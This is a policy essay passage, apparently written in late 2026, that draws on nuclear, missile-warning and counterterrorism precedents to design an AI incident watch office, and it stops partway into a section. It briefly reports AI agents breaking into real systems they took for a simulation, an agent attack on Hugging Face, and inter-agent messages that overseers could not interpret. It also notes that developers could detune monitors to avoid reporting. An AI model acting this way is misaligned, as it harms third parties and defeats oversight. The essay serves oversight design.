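CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, after the Trump administration cut programmes and encouraged staff to leave. The White House has since asked for deeper cuts. In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding a centre that shared threat information with state and local governments, and the centre then had to start charging for membership.

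Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he blamed on lower "staffing and dollars" for cybersecurity. He gave the same reason for NIST now adding explanatory detail to only some of the software flaws in its public database. Small companies that relied on those details to decide which flaws to fix first must now set priorities themselves or pay someone else to do it. Nobody can say how many attacks better alerts would have prevented, and members of Daniel's organisation sell the kind of intelligence that CISA provides for free, but his account is consistent with the numbers.

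When the government shut down on 1 October 2025, DHS planned to keep only about 890 of CISA's staff at work. The legal protections for sharing cyber threat information had expired the night before. Both lapses came from the same spending dispute, which was unrelated to CISA's performance. An AI centre with annual funding and a temporary mandate could also lose its staff and its legal basis at the same time, while AI companies continued training models.

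### Gold Eagle and the flaws that AI finds

AI models have given cyber offices a different problem, which is too many true reports. When a model can find software flaws cheaply, ten companies can scan the same program in the same week and send ten reports of one flaw to the volunteers who maintain it. In his June 2026 order, which also set up early government access to models, President Trump told the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for such findings. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle.

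A White House official said the aim of the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse is to "deconflict and make sure resources are not being wasted" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Engineers from government and industry are supposed to check that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and help fix it. The White House would not say which companies take part.

CISA launched the working Gold Eagle software in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to connect people who find flaws with the companies that must fix them. The tool is more modest than the July announcement suggested, which promised patching at "a speed and scale never seen before". *AI-powered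 vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's claims overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

Both parts of the criticism seem fair. Sorting reports is worth doing, especially for an agency that has lost nearly a third of its staff. But Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and a volunteer who receives one well-checked report instead of ten still has to find time to write the fix.

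Responsibility for the clearinghouse is also less clear than it should be. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that in July the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA. The Treasury knows banks well, but CISA has the platform and the long experience of disclosing vulnerabilities.

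Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warns that the core legal protections for what they share come from the 2015 Act. Congress could let those protections lapse within a week of a bank reporting a flaw.

Gold Eagle could still be useful to an AI watch office, because the software flaws reported to it also provide information about the models that found them. If the number of serious, confirmed flaws doubles within a month of a new model's release, that is evidence of what the model can do outside a test. CISA would have to ask whoever reports a flaw which model found it, and share the answers with CAISSI. Otherwise, officials could not easily tell whether the increase came from a more capable model or from more people using an old one.

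## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's operations centre

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power in the United States, has had a rule since 1980 that lets it demand prompt reports from companies. CISA is still waiting for a similar rule. The NRC's operations centre in Maryland takes calls at any hour from the operators of about 95 reactors, and from hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive material.

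### Two officers on every shift

Two officers are on duty at all times, in 12-hour shifts. An operations officer takes each report and decides what to do with it, while an emergency response officer helps with procedures and communications. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC’s Headquarters Operations Center Staffing* (2018), the officers must also judge for themselves whether a plant is taking the right protective measures, so the job needs technical knowledge.

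Filling two seats all year takes 17,520 hours. The NRC assumed that an employee has 1,420 productive hours a year after leave and training:

17,520 ÷ 1,420 ≈ 12.3 people

In 2017 the NRC had budgeted for only 11 people to cover shifts at its operations centre. Retirements, promotions and a hiring freeze reduced the roster to nine, and leave sometimes brought it down to seven. For 14 shifts over ten weeks, the second person on duty was not qualified for either of the shift's two roles. No serious emergency happened during those shifts. The inspector general blamed managers who had cut posts without understanding how shift work differs from the rest of the agency's work.

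An AI centre with two technical staff on duty at all times would need about the same number of people. At the CNAS plan's cost of $342,000 per person, that would be $4.2 million a year, or 7% of the plan's budget, which did not include a watch desk.

### One, four and eight hours

Section 50.72 of the NRC's regulations sets the deadlines for telephone reports. The table summarises the version in force in July 2026, from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, and adds the written report that section 50.73 requires.

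| Deadline | Main events a plant must report |
|---|---|
| One hour | It declares an emergency; its operators depart from the licence's technical limits to protect the public |
| Four hours | The reactor shuts down automatically, or must shut down under its technical limits; emergency cooling water enters the reactor system; the plant plans a news release or tells another agency about a safety matter |
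| Eight hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working; the plant loses much of its ability to assess or communicate in an emergency |
| 60 days from discovery | A written report on the event |

The caller states which rule applies, what happened, what the staff have done and what state the reactor is in. If things get worse, the plant must call again immediately. It must also report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep a line open if the NRC asks. In a more serious emergency, it must switch on a data link to the NRC within an hour. The duty to report what staff don't understand would have fitted OpenAI's situation in July 2026, when its leaders did not understand what their agents' messages to one another meant.

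Many of the triggers are physical events, such as an automatic reactor shutdown that wasn't part of a planned test, so operators have much less to argue about than an AI developer deciding whether an agent's action was "significant". The rule also excuses a plant from reporting some single component failures if a backup was available, which keeps the number of calls manageable. An April 2026 notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* estimates 563 telephone notifications a year from all types of licence holder, or about three every two days.

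The nuclear industry would like to make fewer reports to the NRC. In 2000 the NRC stopped requiring some reports on events "of little or no safety significance", and in 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, asked it to abolish all non-emergency reports. Sieracki recounts in *50.72 Proposed Rule* that the commissioners let the staff work on a narrower change, provided that it did not "unacceptably degrade NRC's situational awareness". In November 2022 the staff concluded that the NRC could eliminate six kinds of notification.

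The NRC has since merged that work into a broader rule. *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (NRC, 2026) set a target of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. That date looked optimistic by September, when the commission was still proposing an overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### A leak at Monticello

The NRC publishes event notices online, usually by the next working day, but withholds sensitive security matters. It also publishes a report when there are no events, so readers can tell a quiet period from a missing report. For example, NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 23, 2024* (2024), which covers a weekend, reads "No events reported".

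An event at the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota shows how notices are reported and published. In November 2022, a sample from a monitoring well there contained raised levels of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The plant's owner, Xcel Energy, told the state government on 22 November. Notifying another agency triggers a four-hour reporting requirement, so Xcel also called the NRC's operations centre. The event was classed as a non-emergency, and Xcel reported that it was still looking for the source. The NRC posted the notice on 23 November.

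Xcel did not announce the leak to the general public until 16 March 2023, 113 days later, when it estimated that about 400,000 gallons of contaminated water had leaked. State officials had known since November but said they had been waiting for more information. The leak posed no known danger to the public, but many residents were angry about the delay. The notice had been on the NRC's website all along but attracted little attention.

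Two weeks before Xcel's call, the NRC staff had published their conclusion that notices of this kind could be eliminated because they rarely require the NRC to act quickly. That may be true, but Xcel's notice was also the main public evidence that the company had told the government on time.

### Three Mile Island

The accident that shaped this system began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps feeding water to Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the command to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the printer recording the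 alarms ran more than two and a half hours behind at one point.

By the time someone closed off the leak at 6:22, the core had begun to suffer severe damage. The plant declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00 and a general emergency at 7:24. When its staff called the NRC's regional office, they reached an answering service, which tried two officials at home, but both were on their way to work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 7:45, and its headquarters activated an emergency centre at about 8:00. The first NRC inspectors arrived just after 10:00.

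Today's deadlines would hardly have changed these times. A plant now has four hours to report an automatic shutdown, so this report would have been due by 8:00. It has an hour to report an emergency after declaring it, but the operators could not do that until they recognised the emergency. Having somebody at the NRC to answer the phone and ask why the emergency cooling had started would have helped more than the deadlines.

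Information stayed poor for days. On Friday 30 March a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Staff at NRC headquarters had just calculated that a release could produce the same figure at ground level, so they took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. The governor held off while he checked with the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie. Hendrie told his colleagues that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

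The NRC then required a dedicated telephone line between each plant and the agency's operations centre, with a duty officer available around the clock. The NRC's *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* set out this requirement for plants in 1980. AI developers and governments could set up the same arrangement in a few weeks. The email about the Medicare intrusion, which sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, closely resembled the call to the answering service.

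Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling by mistake. Nothing serious happened, because they noticed the valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at low power. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer and staff at the NRC knew of the event, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about it. Besides collecting reports of near-misses, somebody had to work out who else needed to know about them.

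### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was also the site of the best-known failure of the system built after 1979. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of its reactor vessel found a cavity about the size of a pineapple. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

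The Davis-Besse plant had resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at a site full time. Most plants have two (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). The company must give them an office and the same access as its own employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Later investigations by the NRC and the Government Accountability Office found that NRC staff at Davis-Besse knew of several signs of a leak, but nobody put the signs together. They included rust and boric acid that kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, and a photograph from 2000 that showed reddish deposits on the lid.

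The telephone reporting rules could not help at Davis-Besse, because nobody had found the hole in its reactor lid. In 2001 the NRC suspected cracks in lids of this type and asked plants to inspect them by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but then let the plant run until mid-February 2002, relying partly on the company's account of its earlier inspections. The owner, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

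A watch office for AI should take two warnings from this. A legal duty to tell the truth does not guarantee honest answers, even when it is backed by criminal penalties. Inspectors who see a company every day can also get used to odd things, so specialists who see it less often need to visit too.

The NRC now plans fewer of those visits. In February 2026 its staff proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical reactor from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). A September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) describes the oversight programme as already "rebaselined". Officials told Nilsen that the resident inspectors would stay, and argued that long inspections bring little benefit because mature programmes produce few findings. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, since Davis-Besse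 also had good ratings despite serious safety problems.

### The industry's private inspectors

In December 1979 the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an organisation in Atlanta that inspects its own members. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends a couple of weeks at a site and grades it. INPO gives the result to the company's chief executive but does not publish it. Other chief executives learn how everyone did at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

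INPO also collects reports of events too minor to fall under the NRC's rules and sends the lessons to other plants. Nobody had done this with the stuck valve of 1977. INPO has shared such reports with the NRC on condition that the agency keep them confidential. A public interest group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC. The court reasoned that the government may withhold information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish.

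The industry supports INPO mainly because an accident at one plant could close the others. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this fear. Confidentiality helps because a plant manager is more likely to admit a weakness to engineers from another plant than in a public document. Good grades also save money, and an industry that inspects itself has a better case against stricter federal rules.

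INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but people living nearby could not know that because the criticism was secret. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. Private pressure from INPO then helped to force out the company's leaders, and it probably worked as well as it did because the NRC had already closed the plant. INPO also evaluated Davis-Besse regularly but did not find the corrosion.

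AI developers have some of the same motives as electricity companies had in 1979, because the attack on Hugging Face brought investigations and political attention to the whole industry. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most electricity companies then had regional monopolies and could let a neighbour's engineers inspect their plants. An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably need its own permanent staff rather than employees borrowed from rivals.

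### What would carry over to frontier AI

The NRC's system depends on licences. A company that conceals an event can lose the right to run its reactor, and the NRC can order a shutdown while it investigates. No American developer needs a licence to train a model, so a watch office would need penalties under some other law. A developer's operations are also more spread out than a reactor's, since its models run in several data centres and its agents act on other people's computers. But the logs and the people who understand them are in a few offices, which makes this less of a problem. Five developers would need ten resident inspectors at the nuclear rate of two each.

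An AI office's lack of operating data is harder to overcome. The NRC can debate which notices to drop because it has decades of them. An AI office does not yet know which minor events come before serious ones, so it should start with a broad list of reportable events and set a date for shortening it.

Tiered deadlines would be easy to adopt. A developer might have one hour to report an agent that is still acting outside its limits, four hours if an agent has entered someone else's system and eight if a containment measure has failed inside the company. A written account of the causes would follow within 60 days. The office could also copy the automatic trigger by requiring a report whenever a safety system halts a training run outside a planned test. A reactor's licence fixes the settings at which its safety systems act, but a developer can adjust its monitors at any time. The office would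 have to know the monitors' settings, or a developer could make them less sensitive to avoid filing reports.

The nearest AI counterpart to resident inspectors is a promise by two developers to embed outside evaluators. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers do this and committed Anthropic to it whatever others did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could learn about internal use as it happens, which neither a pre-release test nor an incident report allows.

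An NRC inspector works for the government and cannot be chosen or dismissed by the plant, whereas a voluntary AI evaluator stays only as long as the company wants. For a watch office, the most important term of these voluntary arrangements will be whether evaluators may call the government without asking the company first. If they may not, they could find a problem as serious as the hole at Davis-Besse and be unable to report it outside the company.

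## Nuclear weapons: missile warning, risk reduction centres and test-ban monitoring

The NRC can learn from hundreds of minor events a year, but the officers who watch for a nuclear attack on the United States have never seen one, so they have had to learn mainly from false alarms. An AI watch centre would be in a similar position with the most serious AI risks.

### Two kinds of sensor, three kinds of conference

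The American missile warning system uses two kinds of sensor that detect different physical signs of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars later track the missile itself. A false signal in one kind of sensor is unlikely to appear in the other. In 1960, before the satellites existed, a radar in Greenland produced a false warning when it picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

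*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, describes how officers checked an alarm. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. Four command posts shared the work, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed the data, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. If the data were ambiguous, the posts held a telephone conference. There were three kinds, each with more senior people than the last.

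| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven display conferences a day, and roughly one in 26 concerned a possible threat. Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects: an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a missile that a Soviet submarine had fired in an exercise. The other two originated inside the warning system.

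An AI centre could use similar stages. A duty analyst would look at every report, call in technical specialists and the developer if one seemed serious, and involve cabinet officials only if the specialists could not rule out a major threat. The stages would also give the director in the Federation of American Scientists' plan a rule for when to use the direct line to the President.

### A training tape and a faulty chip

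On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated an attack, and the system sent the simulated data throughout the nuclear command network. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Within minutes, officers had checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither showed an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

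The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that tensions with the Soviet Union were low, so people doubted the warning from the start. Officers might have been slower to doubt the same screens during a crisis.

NORAD responded by building a separate facility for testing software, with no electrical connection to the live system. An AI centre that ran exercises would need the same separation. Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake in 2026, when they broke into real systems that they took for a simulation.

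The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines anyway, so they could escape if the attack was real. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon the display at the Pentagon's command post also showed submarine-launched missiles.

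Officers at every post decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everybody knew there was no danger. But such a conference automatically started other precautions, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

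The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously transmitted a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the same component had caused three false warnings in two weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. After the second, engineers changed the software to recognise the error if it came back. The error returned on 6 June, but the software did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

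NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. An AI centre could easily copy the first change by checking what its recipients received. If a blank or wrong field caused a hospital's technicians to misread a warning, the result could be as damaging as a missed warning.

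Hart and Goldwater were more worried about how the system was managed. Three Air Force commands shared responsibility for running and maintaining it, and a fourth developed new equipment. NORAD's computer system was conceived in 1968 but did not enter service until 1979. An AI centre that took 11 years to buy its computers would be useless, so Congress would need to exempt it from some ordinary purchasing rules, as the senators recommended for missile warning.

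The senators also advised keeping the people who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. They admitted there had been little formal study of the question, but nobody they consulted disagreed. Both jobs would have to be done at the same moment, under extreme pressure, and they call for different judgements. This supports letting CAISSI interpret reports from AI developers while another official decides whether to act.

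### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that an AI centre receives 1,000 reports in a year and that two of them describe a real emergency. Its screening method catches 95% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average:

2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real emergencies flagged

998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false alarms

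The centre issues about 12 alerts, of which about 16% (1.9 ÷ 11.9) are real. An official told that the screen was "95% accurate" might expect nearly all of them to be real. After ten false alarms, the official might well ignore the next alert. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 incident of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

A second source helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. The table assumes that both sources are equally accurate.

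| The centre issues an alert if | Real emergencies flagged, of 2 | False alarms, of 998 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first source flags the report | 1.90 | 10.0 | 16% |
| Both sources flag it | 1.81 | 0.1 | 95% |
| Either source flags it | 2.00 | 19.9 | 9% |

Requiring a warning from both sources removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the chance of missing a real emergency, from 5% to about 10%. The best rule therefore depends on what action the alert would trigger. Starting a bomber's engines takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it made some sense to do it when only one source gave a warning. An AI centre could likewise ask a developer to preserve its logs if either source raised a concern, but require both to do so before advising thousands of organisations to take their systems offline.

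These figures no longer hold if the two sources share a weakness. If half of the false alarms appear in both sources for the same reason, about five of them pass the second check, and only 26% of the alerts are real. In November 1979, several command posts saw an attack on their screens, but they were all looking at NORAD's data, while the radar crews had independent evidence.

An AI centre would count a developer's monitoring alert and the same developer's written report as one source. A second source could be the victim's logs, a cloud company's records, or a file that the agent left in a public software registry. Some incidents leave no trace outside the developer, and for those the nearest thing to a second source would be an embedded evaluator who could read the original transcripts.

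The centre would also have to guess at first what proportion of AI incident reports would be serious, because nobody knows. NORAD's staff had thousands of conferences from which to learn what a false alarm looks like. In Anthropic's wider search of its old transcripts, the first pass flagged 1.9% of them, and none of those was as serious as the break-ins Anthropic already knew about. From its first day, an AI centre should record how each alert turned out, because otherwise it cannot learn how far to trust its screening. NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its own equipment until June 1980.

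### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Better sensors can show that a missile has been launched, but not always why. The United States and the Soviet Union partly addressed this problem by warning each other about their tests. They had already agreed in 1971 to report certain nuclear accidents at once, and had made a 1976 agreement on urgent "NUCFLASH" messages. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* first published the text of the 1976 agreement. In September 1987 the two countries agreed to set up a permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to send and receive such notices. The centres opened in April 1988.

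The American centre is in the State Department. Its watch officers, some of whom speak Russian, are on duty around the clock. The Soviet centre was in the defence ministry, as Russia's is now. The two centres had their own satellite link and at first exchanged documents by fax.

Most of the messages are routine. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. When the US Air Force plans a test from California, it passes the details to the State Department. A watch officer enters the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land into an agreed format and sends it to Moscow. The Russian centre confirms receipt and tells the radar crews, who can then recognise the launch when they see it. Later arms control treaties added notices about inspections, the movement of weapons and their destruction.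 Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and 2023, or about six a day.

The centres exchange notices and do not negotiate. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had promoted the idea in the early 1980s, also wanted the two sides to discuss crises there. The governments chose a narrower role because leaders already had a hotline and diplomats had embassies. This role also makes the centres faster and more durable, because a watch officer can send a standard notice at any hour without asking a minister what concessions it implies, and the two sides don't have to settle wider disputes first. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sending the notices the treaty required, it said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

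A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching for missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a scientific rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier through diplomatic channels, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews.

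In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use their nuclear risk reduction centres for notices about cyber incidents. The Obama administration reportedly first used them this way in October 2016, to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. An existing channel can therefore take on a new subject, which is probably easier than building a new channel.

### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

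The United States and China announced their own channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in California, where President Xi Jinping supported an emergency line. At talks in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. In November 2024, however, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

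*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. He left out chip export controls, which had derailed the earlier talks. Five days later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's government used almost the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also set up a separate dialogue on risks and benefits.

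That separation is sensible for the same reason that the nuclear centres don't negotiate. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Neither country has to limit anything to send or receive a notice about an incident.

So far the channel has little else in common with the nuclear centres. On 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still not publicly known who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told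 CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither the VOA report nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* gives a date for opening the incident channel.

| | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | US–China AI incident channel (November 2026) |
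|---|---|---|
| Basis | Signed agreement of 1987, with protocols | Matching public statements |
| Offices | State Department; Russian defence ministry | Not announced |
| What each side must report | Listed in treaties and agreements | "Incidents", undefined |
| Routine messages | Several a day under New START | None known |

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests the channel would likely be used when an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's criterion but probably not Chan's. Chan's narrower criterion is easier to agree on, but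 Triolo's would produce enough traffic to show whether the channel works.

Triolo also says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, which the United States still lacks at the federal level. The White House may therefore have promised to pass on information that it has no reliable way of getting. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, the US government could warn China only after the company chose to report the incident.

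An alert might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. It would help if the two sides exchanged a test message every day and gave notice of large cyber exercises, so that each already knew who was at the other end when the first real alert came.

### Shared evidence of nuclear tests

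The recipient of a notice still has to decide whether to believe it. If the United States told China that an AI agent had accidentally attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might suspect that the attack was deliberate. The countries that negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dealt with a similar lack of trust by collecting evidence jointly.

The treaty has never entered into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But its organisation in Vienna already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen in the oceans and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also for radioactive gases. The stations send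 their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which passes it on, along with its own analysis, to any member state that wants it.

North Korea's nuclear test of 12 February 2013 shows how the parts work together.

1. The explosion shook the ground at 02:57 universal time. Vibrations reached seismic stations around the world within minutes, and more than 90 stations recorded the event.
2. Computers in Vienna compared the arrival times to work out where the vibrations had started. Member states had a first automatic estimate of the time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.
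3. Analysts then checked the signals by hand and put the magnitude at 4.9. The location was close to North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009, and the signals looked like those of an explosion. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two tend to produce different mixtures of waves.
4. The vibrations could not prove that the explosion was nuclear. In early April, 55 days after the test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that nuclear fission produces. One form decays faster than the other, so their ratio indicates the gas's age. It fitted a fission event more than 50 days earlier. Analysts also used weather records to trace the air backwards, and found that the North Korean test site was a possible source.

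The seismic and xenon evidence were independent of each other, as satellites and radars are. But the xenon evidence took eight weeks, and after the 2009 test the network found no radioactive gas that it could link to the explosion. A government that waited for both would sometimes never get the xenon evidence.

The treaty leaves it to member states, not the data centre, to judge whether a country has carried out a nuclear test. States can run their own analysis on the same measurements, which makes it hard for any one government to control the conclusion. In August 1997, some American officials suspected Russia of a secret test near its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside government used openly available recordings to place the event under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 km from the site, so it was almost certainly an earthquake. The CIA's outside experts later agreed that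 it had not happened at the test site.

The data sharing is vulnerable because each station is on some country's territory, and that country can stop sending the data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion during a weapons test in northern Russia, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sending it was voluntary. Stations in other countries still worked, so Russia could withhold only some of the evidence.

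Neighbouring countries can detect an underground nuclear test without the tester's cooperation because the explosion shakes the ground there, but an incident inside an AI company produces no such outside signal. This kind of monitoring therefore suits AI incidents that reach other people's computers, where victims and network operators hold evidence that several governments could examine.

Raw AI data are also more dangerous to share, because the full transcript of an agent's break-in may show exactly how to repeat it, while nobody can learn to build a bomb from a seismic recording. The test-ban organisation can give its data to more than 180 countries, but an AI centre would probably have to start with a few trusted government laboratories, such as CAISSI and UK AISI. Each laboratory could analyse the same transcript before seeing the others' conclusions, so the office that first received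 the report would not be the only one able to interpret it.

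## Two fusion centres: counterterrorism and biosurveillance

Government agencies do not always share information with each other. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created two fusion centres to combine what agencies knew. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) got broad access to other agencies' information on terrorism. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), which watches for disease outbreaks, mostly had to ask other agencies for information.

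### Access to other agencies' files

Before the 2001 attacks, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and could enter the United States, but the FBI did not learn this in time to find them. Congress responded with a 2004 law that made the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) the main government body for analysing and combining intelligence on terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism. NCTC is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who now also leads the Super Intelligence Force.

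NCTC's analysts can search other agencies' databases themselves, so they don't have to wait for an agency to decide that a report is relevant. Many of them are on loan from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, and know what their colleagues there collect and whom to call. But in 2009 the databases were still separate, and NCTC had no software that could follow every lead across them. It depended on analysts to run complicated searches and remember what they had read.

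NCTC also keeps the government's central records on suspected international terrorists. In 2009 a name could reach the No Fly List in four steps:

1. An agency that suspected somebody sent the name to NCTC.
2. NCTC created a record in a classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). This took fairly little evidence, and TIDE held roughly 550,000 names.
3. If the evidence met a stricter standard, NCTC passed the person's identifying details to a centre run by the FBI, which added them to the Terrorist Screening Database.
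4. People who met further criteria went on the Selectee List, which meant extra checks at the airport, or the No Fly List, which had only about 4,000 names.

### The attempted bombing of 25 December 2009

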